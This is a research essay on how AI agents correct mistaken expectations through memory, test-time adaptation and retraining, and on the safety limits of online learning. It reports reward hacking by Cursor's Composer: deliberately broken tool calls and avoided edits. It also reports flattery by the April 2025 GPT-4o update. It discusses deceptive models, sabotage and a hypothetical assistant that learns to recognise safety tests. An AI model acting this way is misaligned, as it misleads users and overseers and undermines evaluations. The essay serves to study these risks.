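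Adding the same amount of randomness everywhere is not a reliable substitute for adaptation, because the agent should act randomly only where it is uncertain. Ghosh and colleagues give the example of a tree in which the goal is at either the far left or the far right. The best policy without memory picks a side at random and keeps going that way, so it succeeds half the time. In a tree with ten levels, choosing at random at every fork succeeds on average once in 1,024 attempts.

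Their practical method, LEEP, approximates this. It trains four policies on overlapping sets of training levels and combines them, so that the agent considers any action that at least one policy favours. On new levels, it clearly outscored PPO in three of four Procgen games and matched it in the fourth. In a maze game with only 50 training levels, PPO's score on new levels fell during training until it was below the untrained network's. LEEP avoided this decline. However, LEEP has no memory, so it can try something else after a failure only by chance.

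The image task also makes adaptation easy because the agent finds out immediately when a guess is wrong. A parcel robot that is never told its travel time would have no such feedback to store in its memory.

### How language models respond to results

Language models can keep a record of their actions and results in the prompt, though their developers may not have trained them to explore. Krishnamurthy and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a bandit problem with five buttons. One button produced a reward 60% of the time, and each of the others did so 40% of the time. The researchers added the result of each choice to the prompt.

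In more than 60% of runs with a basic prompt, GPT-4 stopped choosing the best button early on and did not return to it in 500 rounds. The only combination of model and prompt that succeeded was GPT-4 with a prompt that suggested exploring, asked for step-by-step reasoning, and gave each button's average reward instead of the raw history. In a longer test of this setup, 3% of runs had no choice of the best button in their second half, compared with 12% with the raw history.

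These failures mostly resemble the greedy agent's neglect of action C, so they are weaker evidence about overestimates.

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) measured these behaviours separately in three sizes of Gemma 2, an open model from Google. Given ten buttons and 50 tries, the smallest model (2 billion parameters) tried 40% of the buttons on average, and the two larger ones tried 65%. With 20 buttons, the largest models tried 45%.

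The smallest model also had a problem that affects self-correction. If one action appeared often enough in its history, the model chose it again 96% of the time, even when that action earned little reward. The largest model, with 27 billion parameters, did so only 14% of the time. The larger model usually chose the best action it had tried, so it could drop a bad option but was slow to look for a better one.

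Schmied and colleagues asked the largest model to calculate which button UCB would choose. It identified the right button 87% of the time, but pressed that button in only 21% of those cases. It more often pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. When the researchers made it try every button at the start, it performed almost as well as UCB.

Fine-tuning the smaller models with reinforcement learning also made them explore more. Adding a bonus for untried actions during this training raised the share of actions tried from 50% to 70%. The training changes the weights before deployment, so the frozen model makes better use of its memory.

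More recent models can still fail to correct a mistaken expectation. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) gave three models a choice of three actions with misleading names. "Highest" earned 25 points, "Intermediate" earned 50, and "Lowest" earned 75. The rewards did not vary, so trying each action once would have been enough to find the best.

The table shows how much reward the models lost when recommending clothing. A score of 0 means always choosing the best action, and 1 means always choosing the worst.

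| Model | Meaningless names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.16 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.22 |

OLMo chose the worst action throughout, receiving 25 points each time with nothing to indicate that this was a low reward. Austin and colleagues found that when they made all the rewards negative, the models explored far more and relied less on the names. They suggest that models compare rewards with an expected scale, and so treat a negative number as a failure and a positive one as a success. An online learner with a numerical estimate of 75 would register a shortfall of 50 points, whereas a model that expects only a "high" reward may register none.

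### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can learn an unfamiliar game by playing it. The agent gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve every game. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest model score, 0.50%, according to R&D World. By November 17, the results table of ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, listed GPT-6.2 Astra at 100%.

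That score comes from a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, the same model scored 70.3%, according to an ARC Prize figure that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026. The setups differ mainly in what the model can remember. According to ARC Prize, the standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The adapted setup also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories.

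In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 98.6% on the adapted one, with the same reasoning effort. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on the official setup, which discarded its reasoning after every action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and condensing old context improved the score. The weights were the same in each comparison, so the gains came from better use of experience within the game.

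GPT-6 Astra also learned quickly, using fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels in the adapted setup. Its notes recorded the positions of objects, the rules it had worked out, and its unfinished plans. In another setup, where it could write and run code, it built a program for a maze game to compare its predictions with what it then observed. This is close to self-correction without changing the weights, because the comparison shows where the model's expectation was wrong.

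The scores are strong evidence that some frozen models can learn the rules of a new environment and act on them. They are less direct evidence that the models correct mistaken expectations, because they don't record what the model expected before each action. A model can finish a level in few moves by correcting its errors quickly or by making few errors. Researchers could separate the two by asking the model to predict the result of each move and counting how often it repeats a move after its prediction fails.

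The games are also deterministic, so one failed attempt is usually informative. In Krishnamurthy and colleagues' bandits, a good button often gives no reward, so a model has to combine many results. The games also don't have misleading names like those in Austin and colleagues' test. The ability is far from universal. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model from October 2026, scores 2.82% in ARC Prize's table.

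### Following a fixed critic

When an agent must adapt without seeing rewards, some methods use the critic from training, as Park and colleagues' test-time methods do. In *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies*, Alfarra, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2026) tried this on simulated walking robots that had trained on flat ground and then had to carry weights or cross slippery or rocky terrain.

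Their simplest method, QMAX, stores recent observations o and adjusts the actor's weights to raise the average of

Q(o, π(o))

while the critic stays fixed. It makes one small update every 128 steps. The actor therefore isn't frozen, but it learns only from the critic's opinion of its actions.

Alfarra and colleagues warn that QMAX can become unstable when conditions change severely, because it pursues the critic's overconfident estimates. Their improved method, TEMPO, gives more weight to observations where the critic predicts a low value. It also uses a critic that predicts a range of possible returns, and favours actions for which this range is wide. The table gives the average reward of a four-legged robot, which earned 25.6 in its original conditions.

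| Condition | No adaptation | QMAX | TEMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 kg on the body | 17.5 | 19.7 | 21.5 |
| 7.5 kg on the body | 12.7 | 15.4 | 17.6 |
| Rocks up to 7.5 cm | 14.0 | 16.6 | 18.0 |
| Rocks up to 10 cm | 7.0 | 9.0 | 11.5 |

QMAX helped in all four conditions but recovered only part of the loss. With a 10 kg load on another robot, it raised the reward only from 6.8 to 6.9, while TEMPO reached 11.0. None of the tabulated average rewards is lower with QMAX than without adaptation, so the reported instability appears mainly as smaller gains. TEMPO also worked on a real robot with weights on its legs. After four minutes of adaptation, its average score for following speed commands rose from 89.8 to 98.7, out of a possible 150.

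These results count against the strong form for the same reason as Park and colleagues' results. TEMPO even favours actions the critic is less certain about, which is the opposite of the pessimism common in offline learning.

The critic can help because it contains information the actor has not fully used. An actor that has rarely stumbled may respond badly when it does, even though the critic correctly values a shorter step above a longer one. But if the critic overestimates the longer step's value, QMAX will train the actor to take it, and the resulting fall won't lower the estimate. Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge that their method may do worse if the critic is badly wrong.

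### Steering a frozen actor

Developers may also want to change what an actor does without retraining it, for example because a regulator has approved it. Hossain, Basher and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained*, combine a frozen actor π with a second policy ρ that takes a new goal g as input. The combined policy chooses actions in proportion to

π(a | s)^α × ρ(a | s, g)^(1−α)

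where α, between 0 and 1, sets how closely it follows the original actor. When both policies are normal distributions, the result is an average that gives more weight to the more certain one. Suppose the actor steers at 10 degrees with a standard deviation of 1, and the second policy at 20 degrees with a standard deviation of 2. With α at 0.5, the combined policy steers at 12 degrees.

Both policies learn from the same fixed dataset, and neither learns after deployment. On 12 pairings of simulated robot and goal, the method improved on the frozen actor in four, tied in five and did worse in three. In those three, the new goal was speed and the actor was already close to its top speed. When Hossain and colleagues replaced the second policy with a noisy or random one, the combination stayed close to the frozen actor, while the performance of a simple average of the two policies collapsed. The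 method thus limits the damage from a bad second policy, but it also keeps the actor's weaknesses, and no combination solved a maze that the actor never solved.

They also tried moving the actor's action in the direction that raised a critic's value estimate. This beat the frozen actor in only 3 of the 12 cases and scored more than 100 points below it in 7. The critic was reliable for actions like those in the dataset, but following it moved the robots away from those actions, and the hopping robots soon fell.

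The strong form predicts this failure, which contrasts with the gains from QMAX. A likely reason for the contrast is that Hossain and colleagues estimated their critic from a fixed dataset, whereas Alfarra and colleagues trained theirs alongside actors that tried their actions in simulation. That experience had already corrected many overestimates near the actors' usual choices. The studies also used different robots, goals and step sizes, so a fair test would apply the same update to critics trained online and offline.

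### Where the correction comes from

| Method | What changes during use | Source of the correction |
|---|---|---|
| RL² | Hidden state | Rewards and observations from the current task |
| Language model with a history | Text in the context window | Results of its earlier actions |
| QMAX and TEMPO | The actor's weights | A fixed critic's estimates for new observations |
| Hossain and colleagues' steering | How two fixed policies combine | A new goal and the old dataset |

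Only the methods in the first two rows use the results of the agent's actions to detect wrong expectations. A fixed critic may give a lower estimate after the robot stumbles, but its estimate for the step that caused the stumble stays the same.

A system that compares the critic's estimates over time can still detect the error. Suppose the parcel robot values an alley at 14. It drives down the alley, loses 4 points, and reaches a junction where its best estimate is 10. With γ at 0.9, the alley now appears to be worth −4 + 0.9 × 10 = 5, so the original estimate was 9 points too high. A robot with memory could record this and avoid the alley next time. QMAX does not make this comparison and has no access to the reward of −4.

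The comparison can miss the error if the critic also overrates the junction, as when the robot overrated both the high street and the lane. The robot would then learn of the error only from the rewards on the rest of the trip.

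## Retraining after deployment and mistakes that cannot be undone

A robot that remembers its failures avoids the overrated alley only for as long as the memory lasts. Retraining changes the weights, so every copy of the robot receives the correction. Suppose 1,000 copies take the alley every morning and lose 6.3 points each, and one round of training on the results corrects the estimate. Over 100 mornings, the fleet loses 630,000 points with frozen weights, 44,100 with weekly retraining, and 6,300 with nightly retraining. Even with nightly retraining, the fleet makes 1,000 tries before any copy can benefit from the first, whereas the single learner in the three-action example needed only two tries of action B.

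In this arithmetic, every mistake is a loss that later deliveries can make up. The benefit of retraining a frozen agent depends largely on whether that is true.

### A bound on the total loss

In 2021, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described conditions under which regular retraining would handle unfamiliar situations. He calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much. What matters is the system's average behaviour over a period far longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain it. When conditions change, the system may do badly for a while, but none of its mistakes does much harm before developers retrain it on the decisions it now faces.

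The formal version uses three quantities:

- ρ (rho) is the most that one decision can cost. It is the largest difference in expected value between any two outputs at the same moment, assuming the system behaves as intended from then on.
- k is the delay before retraining. The system that makes decision t + k has trained on everything up to decision t.
- T is the total number of decisions.

The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that always behaves as intended, within O(ρk√T), or at most a fixed multiple of ρk√T. The table omits that multiple and uses ρ = 1 and T = 1,000,000.

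| Delay k | Bound on the total loss | Average per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| No retraining | None | None |

No system can lose more than ρT, which is 1,000,000 here, so the bound is informative only if k is well below √T. The bound does not apply to a frozen agent.

To see where the bound comes from, imagine that a system that behaves as intended makes all the decisions, and that we hand them over to the actual system one at a time, starting with the first. Each handover lowers the expected total by the difference between two outputs at that moment, which is at most ρ. After T handovers, these differences add up to the whole loss. Training therefore has to keep their sum small, and the theory of online learning has a standard result about such sums. For gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, the total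 loss relative to the best fixed weights is at most

D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2

where η (eta) is the step size, D is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones, and G is the steepest slope of the loss. Small steps make the first term large, because the learner takes a long time to arrive. Large steps make the second term large, because the learner overreacts to each result. If D and G are both 1 and T is 1,000,000, the best step size is 0.001. Both terms are then 500, and their sum is 1,000, or √T.

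The proof requires a convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl, so that going downhill from anywhere leads towards the lowest point. A neural network's loss is not convex. Christiano expects a similar bound to hold if gradient descent can easily find the intended behaviour, but he has not proved it. Kumar and colleagues' experiments give some reason for doubt, since the errors of some of their online learners settled well above zero. However, those learners used bootstrapped targets. In Christiano's argument, the value of a decision already includes its later consequences, so learning is more like a bandit problem, where correction is more reliable.

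That requires someone to know the value of a decision when the system trains on it, although its consequences may take years to appear. In practice, training has to rely on a judgement that is sometimes wrong. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, suggest adding a term for this:

O(ρk√T + ρε′T)

Here ε′ is the share of cases in which the system still makes mistakes after it has learned to do well on its training objective. If ε′ is 1% and k is 1, the bound is 1,000 + 10,000 for a million decisions and 10,000 + 1,000,000 for 100 million. Faster retraining reduces only the first term.

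Buhl and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, also describe how a developer might keep the stakes low. Their hypothetical agent does AI research in a data centre with no outside connection. It works for perhaps 12 hours and sends out something like a research paper, then the developer resets the data centre. Two copies of the model debate whether its answers and actions are right, a judge rewards the winner, and the developer retrains the model on the results throughout deployment. The developer would have to show that serious sabotage takes more bad actions than the agent is likely to take in one run. If a run has 1,000 actions and the error rate is 1%, the agent takes about ten bad actions, so sabotage would have to require many more than ten. The sketch still has large gaps, such as how to tell whether a model is deliberately avoiding strategies that training would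 reward.

### What a delay costs

A delay may do less harm than Christiano's target suggests. *Slow Learners are Fast* (2009) showed that when the loss is convex and results always arrive τ decisions late, the total loss over T decisions grows only as √(τT). The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) gives this as the best possible rate. With a delay of 100 and a million decisions, it comes to about 10,000 instead of 100,000.

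One way to understand the square root is to imagine 100 separate learners taking turns. Each makes every hundredth decision, so the result of its last decision arrives by its next turn. Each learner makes 10,000 decisions and loses about √10,000 = 100, so together they lose about 10,000.

Often only some results are late. *Universal Online Convex Optimization With Delayed Feedback* (Qiu, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) gives a regret bound of roughly √(T + d), where T is the number of decisions and d is the sum of all the delays. If one result in a hundred arrives 100 decisions late and the others arrive at once, then over a million decisions d is also a million and the bound is about 1,400. A few late results therefore do little damage. But these proofs also assume convex losses, and they limit only total regret, which is of little use if a single decision can cause irreversible harm.

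### Online learning as repeated deployment

Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, raised this objection when asked whether the danger of a model acquiring the wrong goal depends on a split between training and deployment, and so might fade if models kept learning. He answered that online learning hardly changes the analysis. A model that has learned online up to step t has the same weights as one trained up to step t and then deployed, so it is just as likely to have the wrong goal. The main difference, he said, is that training usually takes place in a protected setting, so learning in the real world is more dangerous.

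The CoinRun agent learned to run to the end of the level, so it runs past the first coin it meets that is placed elsewhere, whether or not it is still learning. Further training can then correct it, which is useful when the agent loses only one level by its mistake. But Hubinger defines a catastrophe as something unrecoverable, so an update afterward cannot undo it.

Christiano's argument is compatible with this. Even with a delay of one decision, a model makes each decision with weights that have not yet learned from it. Christiano assumes that no such decision does great harm, and so that the system cannot quickly seize resources or corrupt its own training. Under both arguments, retraining can correct mistakes only if this assumption holds. Buhl and colleagues likewise accept that their case fails when a few errors can do great damage, because they can then no longer rely on online training.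 For such settings they suggest, among other ideas, applying similar checks to candidate actions before the agent carries one out.

Outcomes can still be bad when stakes are low. Christiano notes that thousands of small changes can make things worse if people cannot understand what the system is doing. The term ρε′T would then keep growing, even though no single decision would be a catastrophe.

Hubinger conceded that frequent updates might deter a deceptive model, one that behaves well only to avoid modification, from acting on its real goal. But this could also make matters worse, because developers at least get a warning if the model misbehaves early and the damage can be repaired.

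### Why trial and error cannot find traps safely

A trap is a state from which the agent can never get back to a good one. Suppose the alley ends in a hidden flight of steps that would wreck the robot. The robot still values the alley at 14. One trial would reveal the overestimate, but the robot would be wrecked before it could use the result. If the whole fleet sets out at the same time, 1,000 robots are lost before the nightly update.

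Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate the difficulty with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, but the agent doesn't know which is which. If it tries one action to find out, it can never take the other, so no learning algorithm can guarantee a good result without further information.

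More exploration increases the risk of a mistake that cannot be undone. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) study agents that are guaranteed to eventually act optimally in any computable environment. Such an agent must keep trying everything, because an option it neglects might be better. If each trial has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, it has less than a 0.7% chance of surviving 500 trials. Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent eventually either is destroyed or loses all access to the states in which it could be destroyed, which they call incapacitation. The proof assumes that the environment offers no way to earn nearly the maximum reward forever.

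This definition compares an agent's reward with the best it can still get from its current state, so an agent that has fallen into a trap can still count as optimal. Practical agents explore much less than the theorem requires, and they don't have to handle every computable environment. But a greedy agent doesn't need to explore to enter a trap whose value it overestimates.

Online learning is usually judged by total loss, which doesn't show whether the mistakes can be undone. A total loss of 1,000 over a million decisions is excellent if each unit is a late parcel, but terrible if each is a fatal accident. Even if each decision independently has only a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, a million decisions have a 63% chance of causing at least one.

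In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) score an agent by multiplying its chances of getting through each step safely, instead of adding up its rewards. The agent can ask a mentor, who shows it what to do in the current situation. They prove that, in general, an algorithm that doesn't keep asking at a constant rate is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could always avoid one.

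They also prove a more hopeful result for mentors whose behavior is simple enough to learn by standard methods. They assume that advice for one situation works nearly as well in a similar one, with a loss at most proportional to the distance between the two. The agent can then act alone in familiar situations and ask the mentor in unfamiliar ones. As the number of steps grows, the agent becomes almost as safe as the mentor, and the share of steps on which it asks falls towards zero.

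The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this to earning reward in environments with traps, but the guarantee can take a very long time to become useful. Over T steps, the total loss grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is the number of features that describe a situation. Ignoring constants, the average loss per step falls to 0.1 after 10,000 steps with one feature, but only after 10²² steps with ten.

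For traps, the correction has to come from another source before the agent acts. A frozen agent could also ask for help in unfamiliar situations, but it would have to ask again every time unless it stored the answers in memory.

### How often deployed systems retrain

Most widely used language models in 2026 are frozen between releases. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes how developers usually train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and then deploy it. They may collect user feedback, but they use it to train a separate new version. S&P Global (2026) likewise reports that most deployed generative AI systems do not update their weights during use.

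Many products have persistent memory. When ChatGPT recalls a user's name from an earlier chat, it reads stored information into its context, and its weights stay the same. Developers can delete a harmful document from this memory, but they have no reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

Developers can also update a model with less compute than retraining all its weights would take. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in Transformer, describes mixing new data with old to prevent forgetting, and using low-rank adaptation, which adds small trainable layers to a frozen model.

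Some products retrain much more often. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit in Cursor's code editor and handles over 400 million requests a day. The company reports that it needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next training step.

They explain the training with a simplified reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user accepts with probability p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

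0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so it pays to show the suggestion only if p is above 25%. Suppose the model behaves as though p were 40% for a certain kind of suggestion, when it is really 10%. It keeps showing these suggestions, loses 0.15 each time on average, and learns to show fewer. This is much like self-correction, although Tab's training, like REINFORCE, needs no value estimates. It also has the usual blind spot, because a suggestion that Tab withholds provides no evidence that the user would have accepted it.

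The new version made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed. The improvement came from leaving out suggestions that users would have rejected.

In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described similar training for Composer, Cursor's coding agent, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor says it can release a new version as often as every five hours. In each cycle, it collects billions of tokens (pieces of text) from interactions with Composer, turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts the weights and tests the result before releasing it. In a comparison on live users, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delays fell by 10.3%.

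Cursor can simulate a computer much more accurately than it can simulate the person using it, so it retrains on live use. The live data come from situations the current model encounters, including those its own actions lead to. The reported gains are modest, and they don't show how much the same amount of extra training on older data would have achieved.

The delay bounds give a rough idea of how much the short interval between updates helps. Under the √(τT) rule, the average loss, as a share of the worst possible loss, is about one divided by the square root of the number of updates. Over a year, that share is about 1.5% for a model updated every two hours (4,380 updates) and 50% for one updated four times. Neither figure is a forecast, since these models are not convex learners.

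### When live feedback rewards the wrong thing

Retraining corrects bad behaviour only if that behaviour lowers the reward. Cursor originally discarded any example in which Composer made a broken tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples brought no negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

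In another case, part of the reward depended on the quality of Composer's edits. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor changed the reward after noticing that the share of interactions with edits had begun to fall sharply. More frequent updates would not have solved either problem. Neither bad habit lowered the reward, so each round of training reinforced the habit until people intervened.

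Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are more likely in live training but also harder to hide, because users who want to get work done will notice them. This is plausible for broken tool calls, but less so for bad behaviour that users like.

OpenAI's update of GPT-4o on April 25, 2025, for example, caused the model to flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions, according to the company's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update*, in The Decoder, reports that the usual evaluations and small user tests did not reveal the problem, though some experts had expressed concerns. ChatGPT's memory made the effect stronger.

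This was an ordinary release, not continuous learning, and OpenAI began to withdraw it after three days. Restoring the old weights stopped the flattery but could not undo anything users had already done on the model's advice.

### Tests that describe an earlier model

Continued learning can also damage what a model already does well, as it did in the forked tandem experiment. Later training changes the same weights that make the model refuse harmful requests, so it may forget its safety training as it learns other things. Buhl and colleagues warn that an agent that becomes more capable during deployment may gain access to more harmful actions, which would raise ρ after the developer had judged the stakes to be low.

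The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagines a coding assistant that learns from its users for six months. Security researchers discuss software vulnerabilities with it, so it becomes better at exploiting them. Other users, most of them with a legitimate purpose, object when it refuses a request. If training rewards user satisfaction, the assistant learns to give in more often. Suppose five of every 100 users who object want to attack someone. All 100 are satisfied when the assistant gives in, and the victims give no feedback. The model could also learn to recognise the style of a safety test and behave more carefully there. These cases are hypothetical, but none requires an attack on the training process.

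A safety evaluation of a frozen model stays accurate until the next release, at least for the situations it covers. If developers release a new version every five hours, a two-week evaluation ends about 67 versions later. Cursor's automated tests before each release can catch a sudden drop in performance, but the GPT-4o case shows how easily tests miss a fault they weren't designed to find. With continuous testing, the model may also learn to pass the tests without becoming safer.

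Even regular retraining on recent tasks may not improve a model's performance on later ones. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built a model whose accuracy on tasks labelled 2027 stayed at zero after retraining on tasks labelled 2025 and then 2026.

One remedy the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes is to limit how far a model may drift from the version evaluators tested, and to evaluate it again if it drifts further. Developers could also log what the model learns, or keep the parts responsible for safe behaviour fixed while other parts learn. Researchers might one day check after every update whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals are still intact, but current methods for studying those mechanisms assume that the model does not change.
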